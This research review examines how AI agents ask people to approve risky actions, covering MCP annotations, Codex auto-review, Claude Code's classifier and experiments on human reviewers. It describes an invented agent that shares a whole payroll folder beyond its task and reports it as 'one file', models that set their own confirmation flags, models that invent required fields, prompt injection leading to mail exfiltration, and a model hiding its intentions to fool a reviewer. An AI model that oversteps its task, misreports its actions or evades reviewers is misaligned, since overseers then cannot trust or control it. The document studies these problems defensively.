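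Before a consequential action a, the monitor combines the recorded state S with the proposed action to project its overall effect, Φ(S, a). It then compares that effect with the user's policy P:

V(P, S, a) = unknown, if the record behind a is incomplete; violation, if Φ(S, a) breaks P; allowed, otherwise.

Separating "unknown" from "violation" keeps missing records from being mistaken for safety or for proof of wrongdoing. As written, though, the formula checks for missing records first, so an action that plainly breaks a rule would be labeled "unknown" if any part of its history were missing. A gate that blocks both results would work the same either way, but a reviewer would want to see the known violation.

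Hossain and colleagues tested the monitor on 120 actions that broke a policy. It flagged 107 (89.2%), returned "unknown" for six and missed seven. Among 120 harmless actions, it raised five false alerts and returned "unknown" twice. It detected 95.0% of violations visible in the action itself and 86.2% of those that depended on earlier steps. Without the links between files, the second rate fell to 60.0%.

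The monitor also worked as a gate that blocked violations and unknowns. With two small language models as agents, forbidden actions went through in 6 and 7 of 120 attack runs, down from 52 and 58. Each agent completed four fewer of its 120 harmless tasks.

These results depend on how complete the records are. When the researchers removed part of the record, detection of multi-step violations fell from 86.2% to 63.8%, and false alerts rose from five to eight. Blocking every unknown also cut completion of harmless tasks to 76.7%, compared with 83% and 88% for the two agents with full records. An office agent that uses different companies' mail, storage and accounting services would probably often have similar gaps in its records.

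The test cases were scripted variants of 24 templates, so 120 actions give less evidence than 120 unrelated incidents would. The cases also simulated attacks, not honest mistakes, but the file tracing should work the same way for both because it depends on what the agent did, not why.

### The accountant's folder with computed values

Software could have filled in most of the accountant request without relying on the agent. The computed entries below are invented, like the rest of the example. No software can answer the questions in the last two rows.

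| Field or question | Agent's entry | Computed entry | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversibility | Can be undone | Access can be withdrawn at any time; downloaded copies cannot be recalled | Sharing settings, plus a rule that outside access counts as disclosure |
| Blast radius | One file | 214 files, plus any added later | Folder listing and the storage service's sharing rules |
| Data touched | Summary totals | Passes on payroll records (12 files) and other business files; 9 scanned files unknown | Text search of the files |
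| External recipient | The accountant | One address outside the firm, saved in its contacts as the accountant | Address and contact lookup |
| Should the accountant see payroll? | Not addressed | Not computable | The owner decides |
| Did the owner want to share the whole folder? | Not addressed | Not computable | The owner decides |

The computed form corrects the agent's mistakes but doesn't show whether the share is acceptable. The accountant may prepare the firm's payroll and need the 12 files, but if they only check the annual accounts, the firm would be disclosing its employees' pay for no reason. An engagement letter in the firm's files might help settle the question, but someone would still have to judge whether it applied.

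The Ledger's monitor might not have stopped the share either. The owner asked for a summary but never said that the accountant must not receive anything else. Unless a person or a model had turned that request into a restriction, the action would not have broken any of the monitor's rules.

Computing the entries can create privacy and accuracy problems. A program has to open files to find payroll records, and their owner may not want an outside service to do that. The text search could also mistake a blank salary template for real payroll data, or miss a spreadsheet with unusual headings. Each entry should therefore include the method used, so that a reviewer can tell a folder count from a text search that may be wrong.

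The entries can also go out of date before the reviewer answers. If a colleague adds a file while the request is waiting, "214 files" becomes false. UT Austin recommends tying an approval to a digital fingerprint of the exact action, letting the approval expire (after 15 minutes in the lecture's example), and rechecking the conditions just before the action runs. If the folder or the recipient has changed, the software should stop and prepare a new request.

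## Risk fields in current agent protocols and products

Few products offer anything like the computed form in the accountant example. The closest thing to a shared set of risk fields is in the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that many AI applications use to connect to outside tools. An MCP server provides the tools. The host, the application the user works in, runs the model and forwards its calls to the server. For each tool, the server supplies a name, a description, an input specification and, optionally, risk annotations.

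### The four MCP annotations

The annotations date from the March 2025 version of the specification. Each is a yes-or-no value that the tool's developer sets. The last column below gives values a careful developer might choose for the invented folder-sharing tool.

| Annotation | Question | Default | Folder-sharing tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| readOnlyHint | Does the tool leave its environment unchanged? | No | No |
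| destructiveHint | If it makes changes, can they destroy something and not only add to it? | Yes | No, it only adds access |
| idempotentHint | Is it safe to repeat the call with the same inputs? | No | Yes |
| openWorldHint | Does the tool deal with outside people or services? | Yes | Yes |

All four values are correct, but they would be the same whether the folder held one page of totals or payroll records, and whether the recipient was an accountant or a stranger. None of them gives the number of files, the kind of data or the recipient's identity.

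The annotations that seem to match proposed fields do so only loosely. `destructiveHint` separates destructive changes from additive ones, which isn't the same as reversibility. A tool that moves files to a recycle bin removes them, but the user can restore them. Sending an email can be irreversible even though it only adds a message. `openWorldHint` covers both web searches that bring information in and messages that send it out.

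The defaults treat a tool without annotations as one that can destroy data and reach outsiders. Like Waghmare and Sufi's rule for unrecognised calls, they hide the difference between "destructive" and "unknown".

### Why the specification calls them hints

The Model Context Protocol specification requires hosts to treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. According to a March 2026 post by the project, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's creators, questioned the original proposal because he didn't see how a host could use a flag it couldn't trust. The project settled on calling every annotation a hint and leaving each host to decide how much weight to give it.

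The worry was mostly about servers that deliberately mislabel tools, for instance by marking a tool that deletes files as read-only. An honest developer can also choose the wrong value, or change the tool and forget to update the label. MCP doesn't enforce consistency between a tool's documentation and its code, as Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) point out in *Don’t believe everything you read*, a study of misleading tool descriptions.

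A developer writes a tool's label once for all calls, so even a correct label can't describe a particular call. A tool that runs shell commands has the same label for every command. The risk also depends on which other tools the agent has. The Model Context Protocol project gives the example of a tool for searching email. If the same agent can read web pages and send data out, an attacker could plant instructions on a page that make the agent search the mailbox and send out the results.

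According to the March post, no MCP host showed the annotations in its approval prompts. Hosts could still use them to decide whether to ask for approval, but *When Neither Side Confirms* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that few do. The study traced an ordinary tool call through the source code of 41 popular open-source hosts and developer kits. In 39 of them, a destructive label changed nothing by default, because seven asked before ordinary calls anyway and 32 had no approval step. The 32 include all 16 developer kits, whose makers leave approval to whoever builds an application with them. The two exceptions were Qwen Code, where a model decides, and the command-line version of Codex, which asks unless the developer has marked the tool as non-destructive and either read-only or closed to the outside. Codex would ask about the folder share because of its openWorldHint.

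MCP also lets a server ask the user a question through the host, a feature the specification calls elicitation. This could be a good way to show users computed values, because a database server can count the rows it is about to delete. However, only 36 of the 1,000 server repositories that Yao and colleagues sampled mention elicitation, and most of the hosts without an approval step don't display these questions by default.

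Other servers require an argument such as confirm=true before they delete anything, and the model can set that argument itself. In tests with one DeepSeek model, it did so on its first call in 135 of 160 runs, without asking the user. The user had requested the deletion, so the action was right, but the server received a declared confirmation that nobody had given.

### Proposals for more labels

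The March post listed five open proposals. Two had reached draft status. One, by contributors from GitHub and OpenAI, would add labels for trust and sensitivity, and the other would add a broader set of labels for governance and user interfaces. The remaining three, unsafeOutputHint, secretHint and trustedHint, would each add a single label. Several proposals are meant to record outward data flow, so that a host can detect when one session combines private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out. None is devoted to reversibility.

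In April 2026, the charter for the Model Context Protocol project's interest group on annotations listed four drafts under discussion, including the first two. Another, "Tool Resolution", comes closest to describing a single action because it is a preflight check, made before the call. The charter left open whether the protocol should have annotations that change from one call to the next, and the group can only make recommendations. Without per-call values, a reversibility label would have the same defect as the four existing annotations, since a deletion tool may work on one folder with a recycle bin and another without.

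The project first asks what a host would do differently because of a new label. readOnlyHint easily passes this test, since a host can skip the prompt for tools marked read-only. The project also argues that labels that help people understand a tool are useful even if no one trusts the server. That seems right for a display name, but not for a risk statement that may be false.

### What Codex's automatic reviewer returns

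Codex's auto-review judges requests individually, which avoids the problem of giving each tool a single label. When Codex asks to do something outside its sandbox, the restricted area in which it can work freely, a separate agent answers in the user's place. Trębacz and colleagues report that this agent considers the user's intent, the environment, the security policy and the action's likely impact.

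OpenAI's documentation describes the result of auto-review as a decision with a rationale. It lists no separate entries for the level of risk or for whether the user authorised the action, though the reviewer weighs both. Auto-review approves some risky actions when the user has explicitly asked for them, so separate entries would let someone checking an approval later see whether the reviewer thought the action was safe or thought it was risky but authorised.

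When a request is denied, Codex first gives the rationale to the agent that made it. It tells the agent to find a materially safer route or stop and ask the user, and not to seek the same result through a workaround. In OpenAI's illustrative sample, the agent found a safer route after four of the seven denials, without a person having to answer. Codex interrupts the agent after three denials in a row, or ten among the last 50 reviews. The user can open a list of recent denials and approve one action for one retry, though the reviewer checks it again and may still refuse.

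The agent's own account reaches the reviewer, which receives the exact request and a shortened transcript of the user's messages, the agent's visible updates, and relevant tool calls with their results, but not the agent's hidden reasoning. Claude Code's classifier, by contrast, receives none of Claude's messages. Trębacz and colleagues don't measure how much the agent's justification affects decisions, but they found cases in which auto-review could be misled into approving commands. They also warn that a model hiding its intentions could write a request that looks harmless.

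Tool results probably help a reviewer catch honest mistakes more than the justification does. In the accountant example, the transcript would show that the agent had opened one file and never listed the folder, so a careful reviewer could notice the gap. The reviewer could also list the folder itself, since it can run read-only checks, but OpenAI notes that it rarely runs them.

### What Claude Code and Cloudscape put in front of people

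The Claude Code prompt in Anthropic's documentation shows a description and a command but has no fixed fields for the four risks. In auto mode, the classifier's rules use very similar categories. By default, it blocks actions such as irreversibly destroying files that existed before the session, mass deletion in cloud storage, and sending sensitive data to outside destinations. When it blocks an action, Claude usually receives the name of the rule, such as "Data Exfiltration", instead of a written explanation. The user gets a notification and can find the action in a list of recent blocks.

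Anthropic's rules treat missing information in two ways. The classifier blocks a forced delete if the command gives its target only as a variable whose value doesn't appear in the conversation passed to the classifier, because it can't determine what would be deleted. Claude can clear the block by writing out the full path, which the classifier and anyone else reading the command can check. But when it's unclear whether a repository is public, the classifier doesn't block a push for that reason alone and checks the content against its other rules.

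Amazon Web Services gives interface designers more explicit advice about risk. Its design system, Cloudscape, includes a pattern for permission requests called *User authorized actions* (2025, last updated September 2026). The dialog has a title, an optional description, the command, an expandable section with the exact inputs, and a menu for how long the permission lasts. The pattern also advises designers to explain whether the user can reverse the change, what happens if something goes wrong, and any long-term effects.

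In one example, the agent asks for approval to release a new version of a program. The request lists the service, the version and the place of release, and says the user has 24 hours to return to the current version. In another, the agent asks to delete three databases. The request names all three and warns that their automated backups will also be deleted and that live services still depend on two of them. PocketOS needed a warning like the one about backups. The pattern has no dedicated field for data sensitivity or outside recipients, though a recipient's address might appear among the inputs.

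Cloudscape doesn't specify who should write these statements or how anyone should check them. This omission is especially important because the pattern requires more effort from the user for riskier actions. A routine call gets the permission menu, a single consequential action gets an explicit choice to approve or reject, and an irreversible action on one resource also requires the user to type a confirmation. If the software relied on the agent to classify actions, the accountant's agent would classify the folder share as reversible. Its mistake would then produce both a wrong entry and a dialog that was easier to click through.

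### Five commercial agents, tried out

To see how much control users had over requests like these, Michael and Roesner set up each agent with a new account, granted a few permissions, and gave it tasks under every available setting. Then they withdrew the permissions and tried again.

The Claude chatbot offered "Always allow", "Needs approval" and "Blocked" for each permission. ChatGPT's chat mode asked before every action covered by a permission, and the researchers found no way to approve an action in advance. Codex had an automatic review switch that was off by default at the time and applied to every tool in the session. ChatGPT's agent mode had no permission settings and opened Gmail in its remote browser without asking, although chat mode needed permission for the same access.

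In four of the five products, the user chose from a fixed set of answers. Michael and Roesner report no fixed set of risk fields in any of the products, but they studied control and enforcement and didn't catalogue the wording of every prompt.

Users sometimes had less control than the settings implied. When Claude created the email draft without asking, its browser log marked the call as needing no approval. Michael and Roesner reproduced this at least three times in June and July 2026 and reported it to Anthropic. Users could prevent it only by blocking or disconnecting the tool.

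| Format | Fields | Who fills them in | Check against the action | Who sees them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP annotations | Read-only, destructive, safe to repeat, reaches outside | The tool's developer, once per tool | None in the protocol | Host software; no approval prompts as of March 2026 |
| Codex auto-review | Decision and rationale | A second agent, for each request | Possible, but rare | The agent; the user can list recent denials |
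| Claude Code prompt for a command | Command and description | The model, for each call | None documented for the description | The user |
| Claude Code auto mode block | Name of the rule, in most sessions | A classifier, for each action | Some, such as a search for unsaved work | Claude; the user can list blocked actions |
| Cloudscape dialog | Title, description, command, inputs, duration, advice on reversal | Not specified | Not specified | The user |

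### How accurate the labels are

One publisher accounts for much of the use of MCP's annotations in the July 2026 census behind *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*. In that census, 74.0% of tools had at least one annotation and 61.7% had all four, but a single publisher supplied 45.0% of the tools and set all four on each. Among the remaining tools, 47.2% had none. Only 3.1% of all tools were labeled destructive. The census didn't involve calling the tools, so it can't show how many of these labels are true.

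Yao and colleagues addressed that question more directly by comparing labels with source code. They used two models to classify 366 tools from the sampled repositories based on their code, and a third to settle disagreements. This process classed 269 tools as destructive. They estimate that 70% of destructive tools had neither a destructive label nor any confirmation step on the server, with a wide margin of error (43% to 88%). Another 20% had the label but no confirmation step. Most of the failures were therefore omissions, which the protocol's cautious defaults would handle if hosts applied them.

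A false "safe" label does more damage, because it overrides those defaults. The researchers paired destructive tools with 25 open-source applications and found no enforced approval in 60.7% of the pairs. If every application asked about any tool not labelled read-only or non-destructive, the figure would fall to 5.4%, leaving only destructive tools that are labelled safe and have no confirmation on the server. Across all 41 hosts, adding tools that the researchers' automated search had missed raises this remainder to at least 10.6%.

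Some of those labels may be correct. Yao and colleagues count sending messages and moving money as destructive, while MCP contrasts destructive changes with additive ones, so a developer who marks an email tool as non-destructive could be following the protocol. Two human annotators also checked 60 of the tools and were sure about 56. They disagreed with the models on five of those, and in each case the models had classified a harmless or reversible action as destructive.

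Asking about every tool without a reassuring label would also be tiresome. For tools that the search had flagged but the models judged harmless, the user would get a prompt in 82.6% of pairs, up from 32.5%. Better labelling by developers would reduce those prompts, but a host can only safely skip them if the labels are true.

If developers leave labels blank, a model could write them. Yan (2026) tested this in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, which also reports an experiment on how people answer requests. Yan collected 538 tools from 36 MCP servers and had three people label 120 of them for the type of action, the sensitivity of the data, and whether the effects reach other people, money or the physical world. The annotators agreed closely, scoring 0.88 and 0.89 on scales where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.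 People can evidently apply such categories consistently, at least when they all work from the same short description.

Yan refined the model's instructions on 20 of the labelled tools and tested it on the other 100. The model matched the human consensus on the main type of action for 90.0% of the tools, but on the complete set of action labels for only 69.0%. Agreement was 77.8% on data sensitivity and 86.9% on outside effects. Yan deliberately included ambiguous and high-stakes tools, so the model might do better on a typical set. Across all 120 tools, the model outperformed simpler methods. It matched the complete set of action labels for 72.5% of the tools, compared with 43.3% for matching keywords such as "delete".

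The gap between 90.0% and 69.0% matters for a disclosure form because a tool's second effect may be the one that needs review. If a tool updates a calendar and also emails the guests, its entry would be misleading if the model recorded only the update. To measure the practical effect of labeling errors, Yan simulated users who had banned one type of action. Relying on the model's labels let through 14% of the tools of the banned type and wrongly blocked 4% of the others. Sending low-confidence cases to the user reduced the share let through only to 11%, because most of the errors were high-confidence. The labels were also inconsistent on difficult tools. When Yan ran the model ten times on each of ten such tools, five got different action labels across runs, while ten clear-cut tools got the same labels every time.

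These figures measure agreement on labels based on a tool's name, description and input specification. Neither the annotators nor the model saw the tool's code or the inputs of a particular call. If a description omits that the tool also copies data to another company, the annotators and the model can all agree on the wrong label.

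## How fixed fields could expose a mistake or hide it

Many of the arguments for and against fixed fields depend on how much effort it takes a reviewer to check an entry.

### When checking is worth the effort

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) argues that people weigh the effort of checking an AI's answer against the benefit of getting it right. On this account, overreliance is often a choice to save effort, and explanations reduce it only when they make checking much easier.

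They tested this with 731 people and a simulated AI that helped them find the true exit of a maze. The AI was right 80% of the time. Some participants saw only the exit it suggested, while others also saw its route, either highlighted on the maze or written out as a list of turns ("left, up, right"). The highlighted route made no clear difference to overreliance in small and medium mazes but reduced it in the largest ones, where solving the maze alone was hard. The list of turns described a route just as fully, yet people who read it accepted wrong answers about as often as those who saw no route. Raising the bonus for a correct answer from one cent to 50 cents also reduced overreliance.

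In a small exploratory study, the researchers made mistakes obvious by changing the route's color from the point where it crossed a wall onward. None of the 15 participants accepted a wrong answer.

These results support the idea that a short entry is better than a paragraph if it is easier to check. But every wrong route in the mazes ran through a wall, so the evidence of the mistake was always on the screen. The owner in the accountant example has no such evidence, because "one file" looks the same on the form whether the folder holds one file or 214.

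The benefit of checking is also smaller for permission requests. The simulated AI was wrong in one maze out of five, but if only one request in 1,000 is harmful and each check takes ten seconds, a reviewer spends nearly three hours on checks for every harmful request. Skipping the checks may be reasonable. If each check took one second, the reviewer would spend about 17 minutes.

Making checks easier may not be enough. *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (2026) reports a simulation in which easier checking did not reduce the harm from overreliance when the AI was weak and the tasks were hard. Making other people's checks highly visible led nearly everyone to check. The simulated people are much simpler than real ones, but someone who answers permission requests alone can't see whether colleagues check theirs.

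### How fields could expose the folder mistake

An agent that writes prose can omit a risk without leaving a visible gap. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) had 800 participants each read one AI explanation of a moral judgment about a picture and a short scenario, then say whether the reasoning contained an error. Participants flagged 39% of explanations from which the researchers had removed an important step, compared with 69% of those with a contradiction and 66% of those with an invented detail. They flagged 15.5% of explanations with no planted error, so some of the 39% were probably lucky guesses.

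In the accountant example, a required field led the agent to make a false claim about the number of files, which it had otherwise left out. Park and colleagues' results suggest that people notice false claims more often than omissions. But their participants could compare the explanation with the picture and scenario in front of them. The owner would notice the false entry only if they knew, or could quickly find out, something that contradicted it.

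A short entry can also be easier to check. The owner could open the folder and see within seconds that "One file" is false. The agent's prose, "This shares the summary", is harder to refute this way because the folder does contain a summary. But some short entries are harder to check. The owner might have to open dozens of files to check "Summary totals". To check "Can be undone", they would have to remember that the accountant can keep copies.

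A short entry therefore needs evidence close by. Hossain and colleagues' approval screen links each statement about an action's consequences to the recorded events that support it, which the reviewer can open. Similarly, the count in "One file" could link to the folder listing. *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (2025) offers some indirect support for formats that people can inspect. In that study, people found the exact faulty step in AI reasoning 85.2% of the time with an interactive graph and 66.1% with ordinary text. The graph laid out the steps for them to follow, whereas "One file" gives only a conclusion.

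Using the same fields in every request could also make an unusual request stand out. If the last 30 requests all had "none" under external recipient, the owner would notice "The accountant" there more readily than in a sentence. In the accountant example, this might make the owner pause over the recipient, which the agent got right. It would not draw attention to "One file" or "Can be undone", which the owner sees every day. An agent that underestimates a risk makes its request look more ordinary, so standing out helps mainly with dangerous requests that the agent has described correctly. It would expose a mistake only if the wrong entry were itself unusual, such as "214 people" for a message to one person.

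Software can check a field against a computed value far more easily than it can check a paragraph. If a form showed "Agent: one file. Folder listing: 214 files", the owner would learn the true number and also that the agent had misunderstood what it was sharing. The owner would then have reason to distrust the agent's other entries, including those that software can't compute. The comparison works only if the computed value comes from a separate source. If the software counted the files that the agent had opened, it would also find one.

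*Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence that the outside information matters more than the tidy layout. The study measured how well readers could tell right answers from wrong ones after reading an AI's justification. A model rewrote the justifications as numbered steps, in more formal language or in simpler words, without adding information. None of the three styles reliably helped, and on a set of grade-school arithmetic problems all three made readers worse at this for each of the three models that had written the answers. For factual questions, having a stronger model check each claim and marking the doubtful ones in the text raised scores by 0.03 to 0.09 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Most of the raters were AI models, which had been compared with 19 students on 40 math questions, so the results may not carry over fully to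 people answering permission requests.

### How fields could hide it

People are used to forms whose entries someone has checked, such as bank statements and lab reports, so they might trust an agent's guess more when it appears in the same layout. Direct evidence for this is limited. *VArify* (2026), which describes a tool for checking AI answers in food science, cites a study in which even experts on knowledge graphs could over-trust wrong answers that came with helpful-looking visualizations. Hossain and colleagues warn that a confident but wrong summary in their own approval screen could make reviewers rely on it too much, and they propose testing this with deliberately wrong summaries.

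The maze results count slightly against the argument. If simply having an explanation made people more trusting, the written list of turns should have increased overreliance, but it did not. However, a form might look official in a way that a list of turns doesn't. In the accountant example, the form would mislead the owner only if the owner mistook "One file" for a count made by software. A label such as "agent's estimate" might prevent that, if people read it.

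Fixed categories can also hide an agent's doubts. An agent might write in prose that an action "can probably be undone, though I haven't checked the sharing settings", but if it had to choose between "can be undone" and "cannot be undone", it would have to leave out that warning. Park and colleagues found that confident wording made people less likely to notice errors, although it did not change how much they agreed with or trusted the AI. Leaving out an agent's doubts could therefore make reviewers less likely to notice its mistakes.

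Losing the agent's hedges matters only if it hedges more when it is wrong. Zhu and colleagues had a model rewrite answers in more doubtful language, starting with those in which the answering model had the least confidence. In most cases this worked no better than hedging every answer or none, which suggests that the models' confidence was a poor guide to whether they were wrong. In the accountant example, the agent didn't hedge at all, writing that the share "can be undone". For agents that do express useful doubts, a short free-text note beside each category would preserve them.

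A more serious problem arises when a required field calls for information the agent doesn't have. OpenAI promises in its developer guide, *Structured Outputs*, that models using the feature will not omit a required field or choose a value outside the permitted list. This guarantees the format of an answer but not its accuracy, so "One file" would be valid whatever the folder contained.

Usman (2026), in *PhantomFill*, gave 13 models a social media post with counts of likes and replies, but not the replies themselves, and asked how people had reacted. The models answered in prose, in a form with an "insufficient evidence" option, and in a form that required an answer in every field. GPT-5.5 invented a reaction in 2% of the prose trials, in none of the trials with the option, and in all 40 trials with required fields. Ten of the 13 models invented an answer every time when the fields were required.

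| Model | Prose | Form with an "insufficient evidence" option | Form with required answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 9% | 13% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98% | 90% | 90% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55% | 58% | 0% |
| Nine open-weight models | 65–100% | 60–100% | 100% |

The open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, mostly did not use the option to mark information as unknown. Haiku and Opus had low rates on the required form mainly because they refused to complete it, which would leave the reviewer with no form. In a second test, about customer calls with no transcript, GPT-5.5 always invented the customer's mood when it had to choose from a fixed list, but never invented a quotation in a free-text box, where it could write that none was available.

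Usman worked alone with constructed examples and did not test permission requests. His results still weaken the argument that a required field exposes omissions, because the agent may fill it with made-up information. Fields need to allow "unknown" as a value, but some models won't use it.

It would not have helped in the accountant example, where the agent believed it knew what the folder contained. A reviewer cannot tell this kind of mistake from a count invented to fill the field, because the words are the same. The surrounding software could catch both by accepting a count only when the agent's recorded tool calls include a listing of the folder, and entering "unknown" otherwise. The owner would then have seen "unknown" instead of "One file".

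One misunderstanding can also make several fields wrong at once, as it did in the accountant example. The three wrong entries are consistent, so the owner may take them as confirming each other. If each entry is wrong in one request out of ten, all three would be wrong together in one request out of 1,000 if the errors were independent, but in one out of ten if a single misreading caused them all.

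A prose request has the same weakness, because the agent writes it from the same misreading. Structured fields make the problem worse only if the reader mistakes separate fields for separate checks.

People may overlook risks that have no field. In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) studied how people judge diagrams of the reasons a car might fail to start. People were "quite insensitive to what had been left out" of the diagram, and splitting one cause into two made it seem more important. Similarly, splitting a "data touched" field into "personal data read" and "personal data shared" might make reviewers worry more about privacy simply because it took up two rows.

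An "other risks" field would only partly fix this. *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees* (Russo and Kolzow, 1994) reports that when a diagram omits some causes, people do not move all of the missing probability to the "all other" category. Neither study asked people to approve actions, but in both, as with a permission request, people estimated risk from a list that someone else had drawn up.

In the accountant example, the most important question without a field is whether the owner wanted to share a folder at all. Salerno and colleagues observe that agents can respect their permissions and still go beyond the scope of the task, as this one did. The missing field makes matters worse only if the owner would be more likely to think of the question when reading prose. That seems plausible when the prose restates the task, since "You asked me to send the summary, so I'm sharing the folder" shows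 the owner the mismatch. The agent's actual sentence didn't show it. Quoting the owner's original instruction above the fields or the prose, as Hossain and colleagues do with the user's restriction, would make it easier to compare the request with the task.

### An illustrative calculation

Fields could help with requests that the agent describes correctly and hurt with those it misjudges. A single unsafe approval rate can't separate the two effects. Let e be the share of harmful requests whose risk the agent misjudges, a the share of those that reviewers approve, and b the share of correctly described harmful requests that they approve. Then:

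unsafe approval rate = e·a + (1 − e)·b

Suppose that the agent misjudges 30% of harmful requests (e = 0.3). With prose, reviewers approve 70% of the misjudged requests and 50% of the others. With fields, they approve 85% and 25%. These figures are invented to show how the formula works. For 1,000 harmful requests, they give:

| Harmful requests | Number | Approved with prose | Approved with fields |
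|---|---|---|---|
| Agent misjudged the risk | 300 | 210 | 255 |
| Agent described the risk correctly | 700 | 350 | 175 |
| All | 1,000 | 560 (56%) | 430 (43%) |

The fields cut the overall unsafe approval rate from 56% to 43%, but they also halved the chance that reviewers caught a mistaken assessment. Reviewers using fields refused 45 of the 300 misjudged requests, while those using prose refused 90. The overall rate fell because reviewers using fields were much better at refusing requests whose danger the agent had correctly stated, so a lower overall rate does not show that mistakes are easier to spot.

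Both changes could happen because reviewers pay more attention to the entries and less to everything else. They would then be more likely to notice a risk when the entry describing it is accurate, and more likely to miss it when the entry is falsely reassuring.

The advantage of fields over prose depends on how often the agent is wrong. Fields raise the approval rate by 0.15 for requests the agent misjudges and lower it by 0.25 for the others. If e is the share of requests the agent misjudges, the two formats perform equally when 0.15e = 0.25(1 − e), or e = 0.625, and fields do worse than prose above that. At this break-even point, the approval rate is also 62.5% for both formats. A study that shows reviewers only correct fields has e = 0, and would find that fields cut unsafe approvals from 50% to 25%. Hossain and colleagues' experiment has this limitation, because they assumed that the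 statements about consequences were correct.

If misjudged requests do more damage on average, perhaps because nobody makes a backup before a deletion that looks harmless, the comparison can reverse even at e = 0.3. With these numbers, fields cause more total harm than prose once a misjudged approval does about 3.9 times as much damage as a correctly described one.

The format can also change e, the share of requests the agent misjudges. If required fields led the agent to invent entries and raised e from 30% to 52%, the unsafe approval rate with fields would return to about 56%. But a field that requires a count might prompt the agent to list the folder before answering, and computed values would correct some mistakes even if it didn't. If these changes reduced e to 10%, the unsafe approval rate would fall to 31%, even with reviewers still approving 85% of the remaining misjudged requests.

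## Experiments in which people approve or refuse agent actions

The approval rates in that calculation were invented, but a few research teams have measured real rates. They gave people staged requests after deciding which ones a careful reviewer should refuse. None of these experiments compares prose with fixed fields when the agent is wrong, though one comes fairly close.

### Four screens for the same requests

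Hossain and colleagues recruited 80 unpaid volunteers from social media communities to test the approval screen of their Cumulative Consent Ledger, whose monitor traces where files came from. The volunteers acted as reviewers for an agent doing office work with email, shared documents and purchasing. After two practice rounds, each person answered 12 requests, six harmless and six that broke a restriction the user had set, for a total of 960 decisions.

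Twenty people used each of four screens. The first was a conventional prompt with a short description of the action. The second added the exact arguments of the tool call, such as the file and the recipient. The third added the user's original instruction and a full log of the agent's steps in time order. The fourth, the Ledger screen, contained the same facts as the third but connected them in a single statement of what the action would do, given everything that had happened before it. In the auditor case, reviewers read that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and would be sent to the auditor. They had to judge for themselves whether this broke the restriction.

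| Screen | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Comprehension questions right | Median time per decision | Workload score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional prompt | 55.0% | 91.7% | 57.1% | 16.3 s | 27.3 |
| With exact arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 67.9% | 23.4 s | 31.6 |
| With instruction and log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 76.7% | 38.6 s | 44.3 |
| Ledger screen | 24.2% | 85.8% | 81.7% | 33.2 s | 43.0 |

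Workload comes from a standard questionnaire on which a higher score means more effort.

The unsafe approval rate fell by more than half from the first screen to the last, and most of the drop came from giving reviewers more facts. Adding the exact arguments seems worthwhile, since it cut unsafe approvals by almost 12 percentage points and added about seven seconds to each decision. But Hossain and colleagues give no margin of error for that step, and with 20 people per screen, some of the reduction could be due to chance.

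The last two screens, the log and the Ledger screen, present the same facts in different arrangements, so comparing them gives the best evidence of how format affects decisions. When one screen has more facts than another, better decisions may come from the extra facts rather than the format. Reviewers approved 39 of 120 harmful requests with the log and 29 of 120 with the Ledger screen.

That difference is too small for the study to establish. After adjusting for differences between people and between scenarios, Hossain and colleagues estimate that the Ledger screen lowered the unsafe approval rate by 7.9 points, with a 95% credible interval from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher. Given the data and the model's assumptions, there is a 95% probability that the true difference lies in that range. The range includes zero, so the screen may have had no effect, or may even have slightly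 raised the unsafe approval rate.

The interval is wide because the 120 decisions came from only 20 people. They contain less information than decisions by 120 people would, since someone who approves nearly everything does so six times. Even if every decision had come from a different person, a simple calculation gives an interval from about 20 points lower to 3 points higher. A study would need roughly 456 independent decisions on harmful requests per screen to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of this size.

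The other results mostly favor the Ledger screen too. People using it decided about five seconds faster than those using the log, and their confidence matched their accuracy a little better. They did no better on violations that depended on a chain of steps, approving 7 of 30 with each screen. Hossain and colleagues suspect that one statement is too compressed to convey such a chain. A one-line field could have the same problem, although 30 decisions is a small sample.

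Half of the requests in the study were harmful, a far higher share than in normal use. If only 10 requests in 1,000 were harmful and reviewers behaved as they did in the study, they would approve two or three harmful requests with the Ledger screen, compared with five or six with the conventional prompt. With the Ledger screen they would also refuse about 140 harmless requests, compared with about 83, and spend nearly five more hours deciding. In practice, reviewers would probably behave differently, because people who rarely find a harmful request have less reason to keep looking for one.

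Every statement on the Ledger screen was correct, so the study measures only how well people use accurate summaries. Hossain and colleagues call a test with wrong summaries a necessary next step, and they also want later studies to vary how often harmful requests appear.

### One dangerous command in a working session

Participants in the Ledger study only reviewed agent actions, while those in Anthropic's experiment had to do so in the middle of other work. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for what the testers understood to be a coding study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not that the study was about permission requests. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text on the screen changed, so approving it never ran anything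 dangerous.

The testers caught the command 143 times out of 1,053 (13.6%). Auto mode's classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%), including 800 that the testers approved, and allowed six that the testers stopped. These figures imply that both caught 137 commands and both missed 110. If the testers had checked only the 116 commands that the classifier allowed, which were presumably the least obvious, they would have caught about 5% of them.

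Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. This looks like habituation, but Anthropic doesn't report how many testers were in the late group or whether the timing of the command was randomized. People who get through 50 prompts may be quicker to approve them from the start. Even early in a session, about five testers in six approved the command, perhaps because they already had the habit of approving prompts.

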